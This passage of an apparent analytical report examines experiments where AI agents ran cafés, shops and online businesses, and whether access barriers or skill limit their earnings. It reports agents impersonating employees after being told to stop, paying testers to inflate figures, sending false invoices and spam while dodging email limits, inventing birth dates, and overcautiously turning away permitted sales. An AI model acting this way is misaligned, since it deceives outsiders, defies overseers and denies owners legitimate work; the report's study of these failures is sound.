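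Mona applied for the seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's digital identity system, according to an explanation from Andon Labs quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. If the website had required BankID, a human would have had to log in. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included its own sketch of a street it had never seen, but Mona eventually got the permit.

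Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an employee's name, because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same thing under another employee's name. Mona could have written openly on the company's behalf, so this was misconduct rather than a result of restricted access.

In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,659. More than a quarter came from two unusual deals. One customer paid $952 for 300 codes for free coffee, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Mona negotiated both well, but they depended partly on the café's novelty. Mona was worse at routine work. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 on delivery, and bought 120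 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

Later, Daily Sabah reported sales of more than $5,700 since the opening, with less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending had been on one-time costs. But sales did not recover. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running Mona's AI model cost at least as much as the café took in, before rent and wages.

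The San Francisco shop has done no better. In April, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a visitor's report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

Neither agent worked entirely alone. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) mentions an Andon Labs employee who lives near the café and handles the till and technical problems, though she rarely visits. Habbe's *Kom för sent till jobbet* (2026) describes a case from August in which a shop's AI manager dismissed an employee for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts, but only after humans had reminded it of the shop's rules.

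Willison objects that the café burdens people who never agreed to take part. The police had to review a useless sketch, and suppliers received emails headed "EMERGENCY" when Mona wanted to correct an order. He thinks a human should check any message or action that affects outsiders. That would prevent some of the worst conduct but make the agent less independent.

### The vending machines that made a profit

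Andon Labs' earlier vending machines show that an agent can make money when humans supply its accounts. By August 2025 the company had installed seven of them in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Humans could help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

The first agent to run a machine gave products away and turned down good deals. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of Andon Labs' own account, reports that the best models could run one at a profit by late 2025. It also lists high rent and wages among the reasons the shop and café lose money.

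A vending machine needs no shop assistant and its customers already work in the building, so running one tests whether an agent can manage stock and prices but hardly tests whether it can find customers. The hosts were also unusually likely to enjoy buying from an AI. Legal barriers cannot explain why the results differed from those at the café, where a similar agent lost money, because the legal position was much the same.

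### An agent that could not advertise

Bottleneck Labs' first experiment, in July 2026, left more access problems unsolved. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, that had 24 hours to grow GutCheck, an iPhone app with 61 users. Saul had a bank account, a virtual card, an email address and full control of a computer.

Saul improved the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt, a site for new products, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. It got permission from the founder of a patients' group to promote the app on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked the post, so the founder published it at Saul's request.

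Saul also had trouble paying for things. It created a virtual card through its bank, Meow, but a fault in the bank's software stopped it from retrieving the security code. Its login for the other card had expired, and when it logged back in with the wrong email address, it found an empty wallet. It then tried a bank transfer but lacked the necessary login details. A human owner could have solved most of this with a phone call or a password. These failures came more from a poor set-up than from a law or a bank's policy.

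Saul's conduct got worse as the deadline approached. It sent users many emails, hired 50 testers for $99.50 and encouraged them to buy the app. Their purchases would have made the figures look better without bringing in any real customers. Saul also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours, finally making the app free. At the end, GutCheck had 66 users and no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of the business's balance, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model. The experiment shows little about demand for the app, because Saul never got an advertisement in front of the public.

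### False invoices and 2,797 emails

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a second experiment with fewer access problems. Seven agents, each on a different model, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each agent had $300 in a bank account, a Stripe account, an email address and a browser designed to get past the puzzles that keep out bots.

The agents earned nothing apart from $5 that xAI's Grok 4.5 paid itself. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on the models that ran them. Most chose to stay idle more than half the time, and one paused for more than 40 hours straight.

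The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects. It emailed free reports to the projects' owners until it reached its email provider's limit. It then paid for a second provider and sent 113 more emails before that provider temporarily blocked it. Next it used Stripe, which emails a customer whenever a seller issues an invoice. The agent billed strangers for audits they had not ordered and it had not done. It sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, totaling $12,350.

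Grok's agent offered to rewrite people's résumés. It collected about 780 email addresses of people who had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, that they were looking for work. One of them complained publicly about receiving about three emails a day. After reaching its email limit, this agent also sent messages through Stripe invoices, which totaled $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents when it learned what they were doing, and cancelled all the invoices.

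The email limits kept the agents from reaching people, but they would have stopped a human spammer too, so the agents were blocked because of their conduct, not their legal status. Poor conduct can also create new access problems. If Tally sent 50 false invoices, its owner could lose the Stripe account, and Tally would then have no way to take card payments, even if it behaved well afterwards.

The lack of revenue is again weak evidence about demand, because the paid advertisements appeared only 76 times and the businesses had 11 genuine visitors between them. Even a good shop might sell nothing to so few people. Bottleneck Labs' GPT 5.6 Sol agent, which offered to repair web pages within 48 hours, at first behaved more like an ordinary freelancer, sending 20 messages, but it received no replies.

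### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' MMM-Bench (Make Me a Million-Bench) gives the best evidence so far, because its agents could advertise and some of them found customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and started five online businesses, which opened on November 30, 2026, and ran for 77 hours.

According to Faisal, each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents could create other agents to help them, but they could not contact strangers to win business. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. Tally's $39 guide might not have met that last requirement.

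All 15 businesses lost money. The table adds up the results Andon Labs lists for each business and combines them with the revenue figures Faisal reports. Spending is the loss plus the revenue.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Approximate spending | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
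| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128.00 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |
| All three | 12 | $825.91 | $3,568 | $2,742 | $183 |

The agents spent less than a quarter of the $15,000 available to them, so a lack of money did not hold most of them back.

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing, so an agent that had never opened a business would have beaten it. Andon Labs described its approach as "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". Astra also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. That was a failure of judgement, because the rules allowed the sale.

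People did buy from Fable. Its funeral-programme business made two sales totalling $338 but lost $503, so it spent about $420 per customer and took in an average of $169. Rescheck Desk, which sold builders reports on energy rules for their permits, came much closer to a profit, losing $134 on four sales totalling $316. Two more customers at the same average price would have covered its loss, if their reports had cost little to produce.

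All 12 sales came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which would have produced 26 sales at the human rate. That difference is too large to be explained by chance alone. At Fable's average price, 26 sales would have brought in about $1,640, which would have removed most of its loss but still fallen slightly short of the $1,711 it spent.

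The reason for the low rate is less clear. Fable may have shown poor judgement by writing weak pages or paying for the wrong searches. But its shops were also only a few days old, and many visitors hesitate to buy from an unknown site, whoever runs it. The 4% figure probably includes many businesses that people already knew.

Neon lost the most. It made one sale, for $128, and promised customers things it did not yet have. A human seller who did that could expect refunds and complaints, which the business owner would have to handle.

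The true losses were larger, because these figures leave out the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs' agents each used an average of about $400 worth of AI over a similar period. At that rate, running the models for MMM-Bench's 15 businesses would have cost another $6,000, more than twice their combined loss. This is only a rough guide, because the models and their prices were different. But for an agent that has to pay its own running costs, AI could easily be a bigger expense than advertising.

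### What still stopped agents at the sign-up form?

Agents in MMM-Bench still faced some access problems. They had the main accounts but sometimes needed to register with other websites, and the three models handled this differently.

Astra refused to accept terms of service and also filed 21 requests for human help, an average of about four per business. Refusing was not legally necessary unless a site banned agents, but it was a reasonable precaution for an agent that did not know how much authority it had. The owner could have solved the problem by telling Astra which kinds of terms it could accept.

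Such requests take little time if an agent has a human backer who answers promptly. At five minutes each, all 21 would have taken under two hours. An agent without an owner would have nobody to ask. Faisal describes the test as allowing no human help, so Astra's caution may have hurt it more than it would in an ordinary business.

Neon completed some tasks that the other models sent to a human. When a form asked for a date of birth, Neon twice invented one, while Fable refused to. The owner could have helped by completing the form or by supplying a real date and permission to use it.

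None of this explains the ranking. Neon got through the most forms but lost the most money, while Fable made nearly all the sales even though it refused to lie. Astra may have missed out on some tools or customers because of its refusals, but it also spent little on advertising and turned away buyers it already had.

### Which failures mattered most?

Most of the experiments involved several kinds of failure at once.

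| Experiment | Access | Demand | Judgement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Market | Trouble with some permits | Few customers by September | Scheduling mistakes and unnecessary orders | Did not tell some job candidates it was an AI |
| Stockholm café | No major failure known | Fewer than ten purchases on most days | Missed deadlines and unusable stock | Wrote to officials under employees' names |
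| Bottleneck Labs, July | Bot checks, advertising logins and payment cards | Hardly tested | Six price changes in 12 hours | Spam and testers paid to act as customers |
| Bottleneck Labs, September | Email limits, caused mainly by spam | Hardly tested, with 11 visitors | Long idle periods | Spam and false invoices |
| MMM-Bench | Terms of service and dates of birth | Few clicks led to sales | Too much spent per sale, or buyers turned away | Invented birth dates and promises it could not yet keep |

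Lack of access may have decided the result only in July, when Saul could not advertise. Even then, some of the obstacles were faults its human backers could have fixed. In the café and MMM-Bench, the agents reached the public but still did not earn enough.

Weak demand is hard to separate from poor judgement, because choosing something people want to buy is part of running a business. Mona is not entirely responsible for the lack of customers at the Stockholm café, because it did not choose to lease it. Fable, however, chose to sell funeral programmes, so if few people wanted them at a price that covered the advertising, that was partly Fable's mistake.

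The agents' misconduct rarely caused losses directly, since the false invoices and invented birth dates cost little during the tests. It matters more for whether humans will keep supplying the accounts. An owner might accept losing $200 on an experiment, but not having an agent bill strangers for $12,350 in the owner's name.

### Would a human have done better?

Neither company ran a control group of humans with the same money, accounts and deadline, which is a serious gap, especially for MMM-Bench. A new business has to pay for its website and advertisements before it makes its first sale, so many competent people would also lose money in 77 hours. The short run left no time for repeat customers, recommendations or a second attempt at a failed product.

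MMM-Bench's rules may also have led to different results from those in ordinary business. Human founders often find their first customers by contacting them directly, which the rules banned. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' September experiment could do this and earned nothing, but they mostly sent spam. A careful agent that wrote to a few well-chosen businesses might have done better than either group.

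With only five businesses per model, one large order could have changed the ranking. The test also took place just before Christmas, and some of the businesses sold seasonal products, so the same models might have done better or worse in March.

By contrast, publicity probably inflated the results of the shop and the café. Journalists have written about both, and some customers came to see a business run by an AI. An ordinary café with the same manager, menu and rent would not have had that free publicity, or a start-up willing to pay $317 for the name of a pastry.

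## Do the barriers or the models' skill set the date?

For an online business with a human backer, the main limit today is the agent's skill or the demand for what it sells. Accounts are available, and agents that had them still lost money. But banks and tax authorities would turn away an agent with no owner, however capable it became.

Not everyone agrees, and some of the best-known arguments come from companies that would profit from being right.

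### The case that identity is the bottleneck

*The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, an April 2026 post from a16z crypto, sums up this view: "The bottleneck for the agent economy is now identity, not intelligence." The post argues that agents can already do tasks and make payments, but that merchants will keep blocking them until there is a standard way for agents to prove whom they represent, what they may do and how they get paid. Payment processors, which take on part of the risk of every merchant they accept, also have difficulty assessing a merchant that consists of a server with no website or legal entity.

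As evidence that barriers are holding agents back, a16z crypto points out that non-human identities, such as trading systems and fraud models, outnumber human employees in financial services by about 100 to 1. If anything, this weakens the argument, because those systems do valuable work under the legal status of the companies that run them, without having any of their own.

a16z crypto is part of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in companies that would build the missing systems. Yellow's *A16z Says 5 Blockchain Fixes Can Unlock The AI Agent Economy* reports that the firm also committed more than $23 million to Fairshake, a group of pro-crypto political committees, before the 2026 midterms. Sean Neville, who is quoted in Yellow's *What Stops AI From Scaling Has Nothing To Do With Intelligence Anymore* as a supporter of the same view, co-founded Circle, the issuer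 of USDC. He now runs Catena Labs, a start-up that builds financial services for agents with funding from a16z crypto.

Anchorage Digital's *Who Banks the Agents?* applies the argument to banking. Its example is an asset manager whose research agent tries to buy a dataset licence for $40,000 a year. The agent cannot pass an identity check, nobody can reverse a stablecoin payment to the wrong party, and the provider of a self-custodied wallet does not monitor it for money laundering. A spending cap limits the loss, but the asset manager's risk committee would still want to know who is responsible.

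Anchorage Digital is a federally chartered crypto bank that sells banking services for agents. Andreessen Horowitz is one of its investors, so the bank and a16z crypto are not independent sources. The asset manager in the example is also a legal person that could open an account. It lacks a convenient way to limit its agent. Anchorage Digital's solution is a separate account holding an "allowance", with limits that the bank enforces and the agent cannot change.

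The bank concedes that wallets with built-in limits may be enough for small consumer purchases. It also cites Princeton researchers who found that the reliability of leading models is lagging behind their capability, and it considers reliability the more important trend for moving money. Since reliability is part of skill, this comes close to admitting that the models are holding agents back too.

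The identity argument is much more convincing for agents that have nobody behind them, which is also where Xu applies it.

### The case that a human can lend an identity

Brian Armstrong was already arguing for crypto wallets in 2024. David Birch, who writes about digital finance as dgwbirch (2024), agreed that an AI could not open a bank account but replied that nothing stopped it from using one. His example was Mike Kelly, an expert on the UK's open banking system, who had connected ChatGPT to his own bank account. The chatbot could check his balance, find transactions and make payments.

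Birch did not claim that skill is the bottleneck. That conclusion also requires that lending an agent an identity is easy and that agents with borrowed accounts still fail.

Lending an identity to an agent has become easier. Arvanaghi's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (2026) announced that an agent using Meow could form a company, open a checking account, get a card and send an invoice in one conversation, although the wait for a tax number would still interrupt it. Each agent can have its own LLC and account. The human keeps control, because by default the agent cannot move money alone, and the human sets daily caps and limits on each payment. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* describes these powers as broader than those offered by the card networks, which mostly let agents make payments.

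Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, come closest to arguing that the models' skill sets the date. According to The Indie Feed's summary of an interview with them, *When AI Agents Run Businesses*, they think agents can already handle simple online selling, and that the hard part is creating a business that offers people something valuable. They also have an interest in the question, since their company makes tests of business skill and runs Pion, a platform for companies operated by agents.

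### The case that access follows reliability

A third view is that banks and platforms will admit agents gradually, as agents prove reliable and the law settles who pays for their mistakes. The banks' own explanations support this. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that bank executives expect customers to want agents and see a need for a middle ground, but think being too permissive is too risky for now. Most banks already allow, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an agent see the account but not pay from it.

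JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on October 13 that the bank would not admit just any outside agent, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026). That leaves room for approved agents. Access was widening elsewhere. Ant International launched its account for agents in September, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026).

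Banks may have a commercial reason, as well as security concerns, to delay giving customers' agents access. Birch predicts that banks will have to compete harder on price once these agents can compare many offers at once.

A record of good behaviour could speed this up. Hadfield and Koh explain that people cooperate more readily when future trading partners can see past misconduct and punish it. They add that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records unless someone builds a system to prevent it.

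New liability rules could make access easier or harder for AI agents. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A bank may be more willing to deal with agents if it knows that a human or company will have to answer for them, but that human or company then has a reason to be more careful about backing one.

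### The later of two dates

When agents will be able to earn independently depends on the activity. Each activity becomes possible at the later of two dates: the skill date, when agents are good enough to do the work at a profit, and the access date, when they can get the accounts, permissions and legal backing that the work requires.

An agent can earn its own income only once it has the skill and the barriers allow it, so the later of those two dates matters. If agents will be able to run a profitable café in 2030 and can already get a lease and permits through a human, making permits easier to get in 2027 would not bring the 2030 date forward. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the barrier sets the date. Models can already do many of the small tasks there, but the site bans bots, so a better model would not give an honest agent a legitimate income from it.

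| Activity | Access date | Skill date |
|---|---|---|
| A delegated agent buys ordinary goods for its user | Partly here, though some banks and shops refuse agents | Here for many simple purchases |
| A human-backed agent runs an online business | Here for most products in the United States | Not yet demonstrated |
| An ownerless agent sells small digital services for stablecoins | Partly here, since it can receive tokens but has trouble renting a server | Unclear, because the records do not show which sellers are ownerless |
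| An ownerless agent runs an ordinary shop | No date in sight | Probably later than for a human-backed agent, since it has nobody to ask for help |

The access date for the ownerless shop depends on more than passing a law. *How to Count AIs* separates "thin" identity, which ties an agent to a human, from "thick" identity, which identifies the agent itself as something with stable goals. Thin identity is enough for a human-backed agent. The paper argues that the law will also need thick identity to hold agents themselves accountable, just as it can punish an employee as well as the employer. That would require a reliable way to tell agents apart, even when they are copies of the same model, and nobody has built one yet. In November, *Law at the Speed of AI* repeated Hadfield and Koh's observation that even basic registration for agents is missing.

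### What does human backing cost?

Simple arithmetic shows when the barriers matter for a human-backed business. Suppose the business earns *p* dollars a month after paying for advertising, hosting, refunds and the AI model, but before paying for its human backer, who costs *h* dollars a month. The business is viable when *p* is greater than *h*.

The figures below are assumptions for a simple online business in a US state with low fees.

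| Part of *h* | Assumption | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| State fees and a registered agent | $240 a year | $20 |
| The signatory's time | Two hours a month at $50 an hour | $100 |
| Liability insurance | $720 a year | $60 |
| Total | | $180 |

Location can change the total considerably. California charges most LLCs a minimum tax of $800 a year, or about $67 a month. Costs can be far higher outside the United States. HEVN's *Brex for non-US companies* puts legal and banking fees for internet companies that need dollar accounts at more than $20,000 a year, or about $1,670 a month, and says that opening an account in the United Arab Emirates or Hong Kong takes 2 to 20 weeks. HEVN sells an alternative, so it has a reason to choose discouraging examples. Its figures also cover companies in general, not just those run by agents.

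Tally's owner would need to sell five copies of the $39 guide to cover backing at $180 a month, or 43 copies at HEVN's figure, if the business had no other costs. Tally's target of $10,000 in 60 days is $5,000 a month, so backing at the US price would take less than 4% of it.

If *p* is negative, free backing would not help. The businesses in Andon Labs' MMM-Bench lost between $18 and $503 each in 77 hours, even though their accounts cost them nothing and *h* was effectively zero.

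On its second day, Tally found another AI that sold kits for running agents. That AI had been in business for about 200 days, and its site still showed $0 in revenue. Paying $180 a month for that long would have cost its backer nearly $1,200, but removing that cost would not have brought in any customers.

### How many businesses can one person stand behind?

Once *p* is positive, *h* mainly limits how many businesses one person can back. Suppose a signatory has 20 spare hours a month and each business needs two, so the signatory can back ten. If each business earns $300 a month and has $120 left after paying for its backing, the ten together have $1,200 left, in addition to the signatory's $1,000 in wages.

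If agents became reliable enough to need only 15 minutes of attention a month, the same person could back 80 businesses, and *h* would fall from $180 to about $93. A better model would therefore reduce the cost of human backing as well as increase the business's profit.

However, spreading one person's attention so thinly is risky. If each business has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $20,000 loss in a year, someone who backs ten has about a 5% chance of at least one such loss, and someone who backs 80 has about a 33% chance. Both figures optimistically assume that the agents fail independently. A person who gives each company 15 minutes a month might also struggle to convince a bank or the IRS that they control all 80.

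The cost of a backer prevents some businesses from existing. An agent earning $50 a month selling weather data could not cover a backer who costs $180 a month. Many sellers on x402 earn far less than that. Putting 100 tiny services into one company would reduce the cost to $1.80 each if the signatory still needed only two hours a month, but one lawsuit could then take the earnings of all 100.

Running the agent without an owner would save the whole $180 but cut off access to card payments, marketplaces and most advertising. That would be worthwhile only if Tally lost fewer than five sales a month. With a guide aimed at the general public, it would probably lose nearly all its sales.

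### Would fewer obstacles make the agents profitable?

The arithmetic treats *p* and *h* as separate, but access barriers can also reduce *p*. An agent that cannot log in to an advertising account sells less, which makes it look bad at business. Bottleneck Labs' agent Saul is the clearest case, because it never managed to show the public an advertisement.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removes these obstacles by having a model run a simulated vending machine for a year. The model's score is the money it has at the end. GPT 5.6 Sol, the model behind Saul, averaged $9,619 over five runs. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, has the top score of $15,515. That is just under $1,300 per simulated month, which would cover the $180 backer seven times.

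The same model did well in the simulation but brought in no new revenue in the real business. Access explains some of that difference, but Saul also had only one day instead of a year, and its app had to find customers, while the simulated vending machine already had them. Astra's lead is better evidence that models are quickly improving at managing stock and prices than that a real business will soon be profitable.

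The agents in MMM-Bench faced much smaller obstacles, since they could advertise and take payments. Together they spent more than four times what they earned. If the remaining obstacles alone explained the losses, removing them would have more than quadrupled sales without adding costs. It is hard to believe that a few sign-up forms had that much effect, though a single form could have ruined a business that needed that particular website.

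A fair test would run the same model with the same products twice, once with a human who completed every form within minutes and once without that help. Neither company has published such a test.

### What if the backers or the banks withdraw?

The cost of backing could rise sharply after one bad loss. In the example above, a 1 in 200 chance of losing $20,000 has an expected cost of about $8 a month. If backers thought the chance was 1 in 10, the expected cost would be $167 a month, almost as much as all the other costs combined. False invoices like those in Bottleneck Labs' September experiment could also scare backers off, even if nobody paid the invoices.

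*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers that they are liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. This may change little for business accounts, since the business would usually bear the loss anyway. But the warning could still discourage people who had not thought about their liability.

Read-only access would instead add to the cost of the owner's time. If Tally made 30 payments a month and its owner spent five minutes approving each one, that would add two and a half hours, or $125, and raise *h* from $180 to $305. A struggling business might not survive that, but one that earned $1,000 a month would. The owner could also move to a provider such as Meow, so tighter rules at a few large banks raise the cost of backing an agent without removing the option. A rule that applied to every bank could remove it.

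Governments could also add new requirements. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents may need something like an occupational licence to work in fields such as law or finance. A human-backed agent that sells tax advice could then lose access it now has, even if its advice had improved.

### Is one permissive jurisdiction enough?

A company formed in one US state can usually do business in the others, so a change in one state's law might be enough to let agents operate across the country. The limited liability company (LLC) began in one state, Wyoming, in 1977, and every state had a version by 1997. But only Florida followed in the first 11 years. The other states did so after the IRS ruled in 1988 that a Wyoming LLC could be taxed as a partnership, which removed the main reason not to use one.

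Agents are in a similar position. Even if Delaware passed its draft bill, the federal rules on tax numbers and bank accounts would still require the new companies to name a human, so the state law alone would do little to help Tally.

A foreign country could let its banks accept an agent as a customer. But to send and receive dollars, those banks would normally need accounts at larger banks abroad, which could refuse to deal with them if their customers looked too risky. The arrangement might still work for an agent that dealt only in tokens or only within that country.

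Local rules can matter more for physical businesses. Andon Labs' founders found it easier and faster to open their Stockholm café than to deal with US regulations, according to The Indie Feed. An agent with a human backer can already benefit from such differences, because the backer can choose where to open.

### How long has the law taken before?

Anchorage Digital compares agents to long-distance merchants, joint-stock companies and early online shops. It argues that in each case trade outpaced accountability until banks and lawmakers caught up. It gives no dates for these cases, though the dates vary enormously.

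| What the law accepted | Early form | Wider acceptance | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| English companies formed by simple registration | East India Company's royal charter, 1600 | Registration law, 1844 | Over 240 years |
| US limited liability companies | Wyoming's law, 1977 | Laws in every state, 1997 | 20 years |
| US contracts made by software | Online shops, mid-1990s | E-SIGN Act, 2000 | About 5 years |
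| DAOs as companies in Wyoming | The DAO, an investment fund, 2016 | Wyoming's law, 2021 | 5 years |
| The Whanganui River as a legal person | Māori campaigns beginning in the 1800s | New Zealand's law, 2017 | More than 100 years |

Leibo and colleagues describe the river's new status as a pragmatic way to govern a place where two legal traditions meet. Winning that status took a century of struggle by people who could vote, petition and go to court. An AI agent without an owner would need humans to do those things for it.

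The two quickest changes left existing legal persons responsible. The E-SIGN Act treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, and Wyoming's DAOs have members. This is encouraging for human-backed agents, which need only small adjustments to rules that already fit them fairly well. A law that let an agent own money without a human backer would be more like inventing the company as a legal form, which took much longer.

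Five examples cannot support a precise estimate, especially since all five eventually succeeded. When a technology is spreading quickly, legislatures can also move faster than they did in the 1800s.

Driverless cars may be a better guide to how access grows with reliability. California allowed companies to test them on public roads with a human driver in 2014 and without one from 2018. In August 2023, nine years after the first of these permissions, the state let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Two months later it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo's cars kept driving. A company was responsible for the cars at every stage.

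No published forecast seems to give a date by which agents will have their own bank accounts or legal status. Anchorage Digital cites forecasts for 2028 and 2030, but these estimate how much people and companies will buy through agents, and those agents could all be spending somebody else's money.
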